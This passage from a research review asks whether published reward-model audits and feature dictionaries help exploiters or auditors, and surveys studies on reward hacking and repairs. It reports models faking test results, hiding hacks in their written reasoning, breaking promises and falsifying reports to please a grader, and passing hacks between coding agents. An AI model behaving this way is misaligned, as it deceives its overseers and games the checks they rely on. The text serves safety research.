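A feature dictionary helps someone exploit a reward model only if it works better than the alternatives, and SAEs have outperformed simpler methods in some comparisons but not in others. They are usually compared with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising a basketball player's name or a grammatical sentence. It also included harder versions of the tasks, with limited training data, unbalanced categories, corrupted labels or a different kind of text in the test. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't improve results overall.

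The choice of baseline had a large effect. When the SAE probes could use a whole text and the ordinary probes only its last token, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole text too. Some features were also narrower than their labels suggested. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms worked almost perfectly in English but didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

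Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. SAE probes did worse on the new prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

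Adjusting SAE features can also be less effective at changing a model's behaviour than adjusting its activations directly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, discuss a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the activations directly scored 84.5, and adjusting SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

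This evidence weakens the case that the poisoning in SAFER needed a dictionary. The poisoner knows in advance which behaviour to damage, and on such tasks a probe often does as well as a dictionary or better. Training a probe to separate safe from unsafe answers would take the reward model's weights and some labelled examples, but no SAE. Shi and colleagues showed that the tuned dictionary beats score gaps and one language model's ranking, but they didn't compare it with a probe, the most obvious alternative for someone with the weights.

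Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs examples of a concept, while an SAE produces a list of candidates. In earlier work, the same researchers used SAE features to find properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or using older text-analysis methods. They add that errors matter less in discovery, because researchers can test each candidate afterwards. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe when the target is known. They consider SAEs more compelling for discovery, or where someone has shown that they are cheaper or more precise.

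A dictionary should help auditors and exploiters most when they are looking for unknown flaws in a reward model, because that is a discovery problem. But even here, simpler methods may be good enough. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a spurious clue in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then found the same clue with an ordinary classifier by running it on millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to notice that their harmless prompts included questions while their harmful ones didn't. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data.

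A reward model is a classifier of this kind, so the equivalent of Kantamneni and colleagues' check is to score a large collection of answers and read the highest-scoring ones, as the commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post suggested. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. A dictionary might still save time by separating several causes of a high score, which the score combines into one number. No published experiment seems to have compared how many flaws people find in the same reward model with and without a dictionary.

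Dictionaries may also capture less of a model than they appear to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parameters fixed at or near random values. Written descriptions of these SAEs' features predicted the features' activations almost as well as descriptions for fully trained SAEs did (0.87 versus 0.90). The partly random SAEs also did about as well when used to edit a model's knowledge. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that training has found a concept the model uses. In SARM, replacing the trained encoder with a random one reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 68.4%. Training the encoder therefore helped, but most of the accuracy remained without it, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

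Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and checked which SAEs could recover. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. The TopK design, which SAFER and SARM use, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

Feature dictionaries are more likely to miss rare features, which are also harder to guess. This is a problem for anyone searching for unfamiliar flaws. Exploiters can often find common flaws, such as a preference for polite closings, by reading a few high-scoring answers. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, training an SAE on more specialised text can bring out rarer concepts. This is another reason a dictionary trained on private preference data could reveal more to both auditors and exploiters.

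## What models do when they learn what their grader rewards

A later model may train on published findings about its grader. Of the three ways that information from a public tool can reach a policy, this is the only one that can happen without anyone choosing it.

The effect of learning what a grader rewards depends on what a model does with that information. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it. A well-known game-playing program that kept spinning its boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking. A report that graders don't notice faked test results could change the coding model's decision, but the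 boat program couldn't have used such a report.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, one set for each copy, with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They then compared how the copies behaved.

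To create a belief, the researchers described a fictional world in which it was true. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because the copy could then have simply imitated the example.

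In early trials, the documents described the wishes of only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. A model that reads that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. The researchers therefore gave each copy a second set of documents, in which another party wanted the opposite. If $f$ is a coding style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, they measured

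$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the copy uses style $f$ after reading that $G$ and $D$ have the preferences in brackets. Suppose a copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader supposedly prefers them and users don't, and the other copy uses them in 30% when the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is then 50 percentage points. A model that cared only about users would have a negative gap.

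To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always showed which party a version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training was too weak to reverse this.

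### Breaking a promise for the grader

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a capabilities-only training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint to cover three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Over the run, the models sided increasingly with the grader, while their choices between the other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

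A separate experiment tested honesty in two copies of a model. Each had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
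|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators.

The late checkpoint already broke promises at about the same rate before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. Nearly all the change came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, which may have hidden some push toward dishonesty.

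This again suggests that publishing a report on a flaw adds little to reward hacking when the policy already exploits that flaw. It also suggests that a report can help, because a reward-seeking model that learns from it that the developer has repaired a flaw has a reason to stop exploiting it.

### Models that have already learned to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with faulty tests until they routinely altered the test files. Højmark and colleagues taught these models and the original versions how the grader supposedly scores list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the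 hacking more strongly.

The documents didn't mention the hacks these models had practised, so the models had apparently learned something more general than those hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result, using a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test. Gpt-oss models fine-tuned on some of the exploits also used others more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to.

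A published report is therefore likely to have the largest effect on models that have already learned to hack something. But these models also need reports least, because they look for information about the grader themselves. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, describes a case where a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

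### How strong the dose was

These experiments used far more text about the grader than publication would normally produce. If a later model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and the web contains 100 2,000-token articles about a flaw, those articles make up one token in 50 million. In the experiments, documents about the grader and the opposing party made up all 20 million tokens of the added training. This training also came last, so no later text could dilute it.

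Even this much training didn't always work. Models trained with the standard recipe, which mixes in ordinary text, could state their belief about what the grader rewards when asked, but they often didn't use it when coding. Højmark and colleagues left out the ordinary text to make the belief more prominent, but on some tasks the models still rarely recalled it.

Other experiments of this kind used even more text. Anthropic trained models for three passes through 92.3 million tokens of documents against reward hacking, or 149.9 million tokens of documents that portrayed its model Claude as prone to it. These amounts don't show how little text would work, since researchers who want a clear effect have no reason to limit the number of documents a language model writes for them.

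The experiments may understate the risk in one respect. The invented beliefs were false and often implausible, such as that a company's leadership insists on double quotation marks. A real audit report would be true and would fit with other text about the reward model, so a policy might learn its contents from fewer mentions.

The experiments also taught models one broad preference at a time, while an audit may list dozens of flaws. Anthropic came closer to such a list in another project by training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases. This was the first of three stages in building a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find. According to Anthropic, tests of how the model generalised showed that it had internalised the objective. Højmark and colleagues likewise say that models in the original version of this experiment then behaved as the documents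 implied. A model can therefore learn a long list of flaws from text, although the later stages of training also contributed to these results.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as passing a set of tests.

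The replication was an individual project during a course, and it differed from the original in ways that could have affected the result. The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and o3 probably went through much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 did. The replication also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, while the OpenAI team adjusted all of o3's parameters. That difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

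Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. They had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so the same recipe may fail on another model that does seek reward. But models may also differ in how much they seek reward. The unmodified Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model says that it may be under evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, preference training cut it to nearly zero, and reinforcement learning raised it again. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32B version. But a model can recognize that it is being tested without trying to produce what the grader prefers.

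The null result weakens the claim that reinforcement learning in general produces models that would act on published flaws. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family.

### Documents first, reinforcement learning second

In both the o3 and Olmo experiments, the models received information about the grader after reinforcement learning. With a published report, the order would normally be reversed, because a model would train on the report early and on the grader's rewards later.

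In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on synthetic documents about the software that runs and tests code. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. The tests had known weaknesses, which the instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention.

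All four models learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. An answer counted as a hack only if it used one of three known tricks, passed the weak tests, and failed a stricter check that those tricks couldn't fool. The models' written reasoning hid or disguised the trick in nearly all of the hacks by the Llama and Gemma models, and in about 30% of those by the two Qwen models.

To test whether the documents mattered, the researchers also trained some agents with reinforcement learning but without the documents, and gave others the documents but no reinforcement learning. Almost no other models picked up hacks from either group's code. This evidence is indirect because it measures hacks passed on to other models, not hacks by the trained agents themselves. Still, it fits the idea that text supplies a hack the policy would otherwise rarely try, and reinforcement learning then makes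 the hack common.

Describing the tricks in the prompt during reinforcement learning had a similar effect, and all four models learned to hack. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

The UK AI Security Institute also reproduced an earlier Anthropic experiment with this order of training. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) that a 7B Olmo model was among their most misaligned after learning about hacks from documents. This is compatible with vigji's result, because they ran reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded hacks, while vigji measured whether a model already trained by its developer would follow a grader's stated preferences. Their result shows that Olmo models can pick up hacking from text in the right circumstances.

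All these hacks exploited software tests. A policy that finds a specific trick to pass a test gets the full reward at once. A reward model's preference for something like polite closings changes the score by a small and variable amount, so reinforcement learning would reinforce those closings more gradually.

### Hacks passed from one coding agent to another

A model can use a hack without having trained on a description of it, because the description may be in its prompt. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested this by letting models that had learned to hack work alongside clean ones. The clean models received code from the hacking model, a shared record of its earlier attempts, or a plan it had written in ordinary language.

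The table shows how often some of the clean models produced hacks after working with a 14B Qwen model, whose usual hack was to change how the testing software reports results. The code samples came from other problems. The last column shows the share of problems with at least one hack when the planner and the clean model could both revise their work after failed tests.

| Clean model | Saw 3 code samples | Saw 10 code samples | Followed a plan, one attempt | Followed a plan, with revisions |
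|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |

With a clean planner, every model's hacking rate was zero or close to it. Three samples were therefore enough to make some of the strongest models hack on most problems, while the training experiments used thousands of documents. Text in the prompt doesn't need that repetition because the model can read all of it while it works.

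The plans describe a method in words, so they resemble a published report more closely than the code does. They affected the strongest models less than working code did, but they had more effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which never copied the trick from code. Not every plan contained a hack, so these figures understate the effect of an explicit description.

Failure made models more likely to hack. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to hack in 14.5% of cases after seeing three samples and 24.9% after seeing ten.

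The researchers also passed code along chains of clean models, each of which saw only the previous one's passing answers. They show that when hacks are rare, the share of hacks among the passing answers changes from $x_t$ to approximately

$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x_t,$$

where $k$ is the number of samples each model sees, $\theta_1$ the probability that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked sample, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen none. With five samples, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% pass rate, the share grows by a quarter at each step. If the pass rate is 90%, it falls by almost half, because honest solutions crowd out the hacks. Hacks should therefore spread mainly on tasks that models usually fail.

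In some chains on hard problems, hacking persisted after the original model had left. When Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on a trick that began with a Gemma model, the hacks became more common and the comments justifying them more persuasive. The researchers showed other models code from the sixth step of this chain. In cases where its first attempt failed, Qwen3-235B went on to hack 65% of the time after seeing three of these samples, compared with 8.5% after seeing samples from the original Gemma model. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 29.5% and 4.5%. The way an exploit is presented seems to affect whether a model adopts it, although the code differed in other ways too.

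A statement about what a grader prefers can persuade a model less than code that visibly passes. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting such statements in the prompt because capable models may disbelieve them or treat them as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and followed the user. A model that finds an audit report through a web search might react the same way.

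Every model that the researchers asked to review its own code hacked less. Separate reviewing models blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions, and they let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

### Keeping the text out of training data

Developers could try to remove descriptions of a grader's flaws before training, though documents that name the flaw are easier to remove than examples of the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The answers used in this stage are often written by another model, called the teacher. For two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's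 answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

The teacher's habits had apparently spread through the rest of its answers in a form the researchers couldn't pinpoint. So if a teacher has learned to flatter a reward model, deleting every article about flattery may leave its students just as flattering. Filtering should work better against a specific fact, such as an odd phrase that one reward model overrates, because a student is unlikely to infer the phrase from unrelated text. This is a guess, since Engels and Nanda studied behaviour and not facts about graders.

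Publishers can make filtering easier by putting the same unusual string in every file, so that developers can search for it. But journalists and forum users who explain the finding in their own words won't include the string. Filtering out everything about reward models would also leave later models less able to help with audits.

### Written reports and raw dictionaries

A raw feature dictionary is mostly numbers, so a policy that trained on it as text would learn almost nothing about its grader. Labels make the dictionary readable, but they provide little text about each feature. If each of the 65,000 features in Zhang and colleagues' larger dictionary had a 200-token entry, the whole list would have 13 million tokens. That is slightly more than Højmark and colleagues used for a single belief, but each feature would get only 1/50,000 as many tokens as that belief did. Most entries would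 also describe harmless properties, and none would include the fact that this reward model will score the policy's own answers.

A written report is more likely than a dictionary of features to affect later policies because it selects the important flaws, explains why exploiting them works and attracts discussion that repeats them. The agent experiments suggest that a worked example is even more dangerous, at least for a capable model that finds it in its prompt. A dictionary is safer only until somebody sorts its features by weight and writes about the top ten, which a language model could do in minutes.

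Auditors can make a written report less likely to encourage hacking without permanently withholding their findings. They can give developers time to retrain the reward model before publishing, leave out ready-made answers that exploit it, and state clearly which versions no longer reward the behaviour.

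## What audits have found and repaired, and what access they needed

A public tool helps auditors only if it lets them find or repair flaws they would otherwise have missed or left alone. Its benefit, like its risk, should therefore be measured against what people could have done with less access. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. In most of them, researchers found the flaws by comparing scores or examining preference data, and needed a reward model's weights mainly to repair the model.

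### The case against score-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system can't examine it rigorously. Such auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter and tend to miss unusual failures. Their results depend on the queries they choose, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's behaviour on them while leaving the flaw in place. Querying also reveals little about why a failure occurs. The main way to fix a failure found by querying is to train the system on examples of it, which may not remove the cause.

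Access to a model's internals allows gradient searches and can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can turn up examples of this but can't rule it out. It would be much stronger evidence against the flaw if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors training data and documents, which can help them trace a problem to its source.

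In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms replies that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who repair it. The post argues that an auditor who also did repairs would have an incentive to find repairable problems. It recommends testing systems on records of how they treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, saying that auditors must at least be able to query a system for an audit to be informative, and that querying carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more access.

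Past records are less useful for auditing a reward model than for auditing a hiring system, because a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those in the records.

### Flaws that researchers found from scores

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Testing every token meant they didn't have to guess which ones matter.

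The results included flaws that a benchmark of ordinary answers would probably miss. Of about 128,000 tokens, one model with 3 billion parameters scored "homosexuals" second lowest, below "jihadists". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the unsafe answers that annotators reject, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. Scores also differed sharply between models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and another to words such as "freedom" and "opportunity".

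Most of the models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. On average, this pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Annotators normally choose the better of two answers, and Christian and colleagues worry that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences between harmful answers.

Scoring 128,000 one-token answers takes about 21 minutes at 100 scores a second. Scoring every two-token answer at that rate would take more than five years, so the researchers used a gradient search for longer answers. They diagnosed these biases but did not repair them.

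Auditors who already suspect a particular bias need far fewer scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open reward models scored three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer almost three times as long. The oldest model gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones penalised length enough to score some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

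The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Someone who padded answers because of published reports of length bias could therefore lose points with these models, at least on similar problems.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer stated with doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred the response that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

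The team also found two previously undocumented biases in reward models. An answer's score depended on its position in a list and on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. The effect of this resemblance was usually small, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers ranked. Measuring it required word probabilities from open language models, but not access to the reward models' internals.

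Fein and colleagues had to decide which biases to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to suggest why one answer had scored higher than another. To check each suggestion, a second model added the suggested quality to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passed if the lower-scoring answer's score rose and the other's fell. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed.

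On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed testing, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chose from a fixed list of properties. The suggestions that failed may still have sounded plausible. The explainer also produced six suspicious preferences that survived testing from 50 pairs of answers scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included preferences for padding, repeating details from the user's question, and adding precise ranges of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues had found that other reward models penalise doubt, so a label such as "expresses uncertainty" could be too broad to help either an auditor or an exploiter.

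Reinforcement learning can find flaws that people would be unlikely to suggest. Bukharin and colleagues used it to attack three large reward models. Human judges agreed that the resulting answers were worse than ordinary ones in 100% of sampled cases for a Skywork model, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one overrated answers without punctuation.

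These results count against the claim that auditors need access to internals to find unusual failures. But the search took a lot of compute, about 190 processor-hours for each attacking policy, and a huge number of scores.

### Flaws that researchers found in preference data

Auditors can sometimes find what a reward model will learn before anyone trains it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets without using a reward model's internals. They used a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other in each pair of answers, and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had only 32 features, with about four active per pair, so a person could read through all of them in a few minutes.

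To find out which features annotators preferred, they fitted

$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ is how much more strongly feature $j$ appears in the first answer than in the second, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4 and the two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises the first answer's chance from 50% to about 60%.

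The strongest preference in data from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets would be trained on contradictory preferences.

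Across the datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's ability to predict annotators' choices. This supports an earlier argument by Movva, Peng and others that SAEs are especially useful for discovery. But the method finds correlations in the data, and a reward model may not learn all of them. The method also can't show how a reward model will score text unlike anything in the data, such as the gibberish that Bukharin and colleagues found.

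Movva and colleagues repaired the LMArena data by relabelling the harmful examples. Training a reward model on the repaired data raised its safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing its overall performance. The SAFER team's data cleaning had a much smaller effect, but reward models trained on its original datasets already did well on safety.

### Repairs by retraining

He and colleagues retrained three reward models to resist the kinds of preference they had found. They took pairs from an ordinary preference dataset and rewrote each rejected answer to include a suspicious property, such as padding, without changing its substance. Training on these pairs teaches the model that the property doesn't make a worse answer better. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

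The table shows how often each model chose the better answer on RewardHackBench, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is an attempt to exploit the reward model.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounted for 60% to 71% of the improvement, so knowing the flaws added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where it raised FsfairX's score from 62.6% to 70.4%, while ordinary data raised it only to 65.1%. The Skywork model gained less than a point on this test too, and its resistance to sycophantic answers fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. The method therefore helped the strongest model least. All three models still preferred the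 worse answer in more than a fifth of the RewardHackBench pairs.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to a reward model's training data as rejected answers, trained a new model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. This is more direct evidence that the repair reduces reward hacking than a benchmark score would be, although the policies' peak quality hardly changed in one of the two experiments.

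The repair tripled the total compute used. Adding more attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method can also miss errors shared by the target and the second reward model, which checks the answers. The team applied the repair to 8-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves, not to the three large models they had attacked.

Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models also resisted some attacks better than others. Retraining a reward model requires either its weights or the data and code to build a new one. An outsider who sees only the model's scores can report a flaw but can't repair it.

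### Repairs that edit activations

A repair can be much cheaper if it changes the reward model's activations directly. To reduce length bias, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's final activations over the long correct answers, subtracted the average for the short correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed it from the activations $h$ of every new answer before the model computed the score:

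$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the activation has no component left along $p$. For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $p^{\top}h = 2.6$ and $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$, which is perpendicular to $p$.

If the final score is a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$, as it is in many reward models, the edited score is

$$w^{\top}h' = w^{\top}h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

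The edit multiplies the amount of verbosity in an answer by how strongly the model rewards verbosity, and subtracts the result from the answer's score. Replacing the final-layer weights $w$ with $w - \alpha(w^{\top}p)p$ has the same effect, so a developer could distribute the repair as a new set of those weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this might be only 4,096 numbers.

On RewardBench 2, the edit reduced the oldest model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. In a test that chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, it cut the average size of this correlation across all five models from 0.10 to 0.04. It also worked better than a correction that adjusts scores for length without using the model's internals, in one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of repair.

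Similar edits made the models penalize expressions of doubt less and reduced position bias in three of the five. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and didn't change after the edit for doubt. The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

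The edits also need tuning. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models score confident wording higher when an answer is correct and cautious wording higher when it is wrong. Removing the direction for stated confidence raised one Skywork model's correlation on this test from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing it at half strength left the second model's correlation almost unchanged.

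This method did not fix sycophancy. Edits that made the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with right ones, or caused other problems. The preference for particular writing styles also remained. The researchers think such biases are too entangled with useful information to be fixed by removing a single direction.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used SAEs to try to repair a different flaw. The researchers used gradients to choose which words to rewrite in pairs of answers, keeping the meaning the same, until the reward model reversed its preference. They also reversed preferences without access to the model's internals, by adding a warning to the good answer and a reassurance to the bad one. They then trained a small network that uses SAE features to correct the scores.

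On a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the correction restored 81% of the safety preferences that the added sentences had reversed, but only 21% of those that rewording had reversed. Suppressing the most affected features restored 30% of the reworded pairs, compared with 8% for suppressing a direction in the ordinary activations. However, suppressing the features lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 87.0% to 81.4% on this model, and from 83.0% to 59.6% on a smaller Skywork model.

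SAE features also did far better than ordinary activations at detecting altered pairs. For reworded safety pairs on the larger Skywork model, a classifier was 95% accurate with SAE features and 51% accurate with ordinary activations. This is some of the strongest evidence that a dictionary helps beyond access to the weights, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The researchers averaged the ordinary activations over the whole answer, which could hide a change to a few words, whereas the SAE processed each token before the averaging. The classifier also compared GPT-4o's rewrites with original answers, so it may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style. The researchers report that the advantage held against additional baselines.

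### Watching for exploits during training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model as it was and trained a classifier to recognise exploits from its activations. They trained one policy, the Hacker, to obtain high scores without alerting the classifier, which they call the Auditor, and updated the Auditor on the Hacker's answers. A new policy then trained on a reduced reward:

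$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $A(h)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ controls how much reward suspicious answers lose. If $\gamma$ is 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with an estimate of 0.2 keeps 4%.

The table shows results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. Beigi and colleagues tested sycophancy, long-windedness and cheating on code tests in separate experiments.

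| Training method | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

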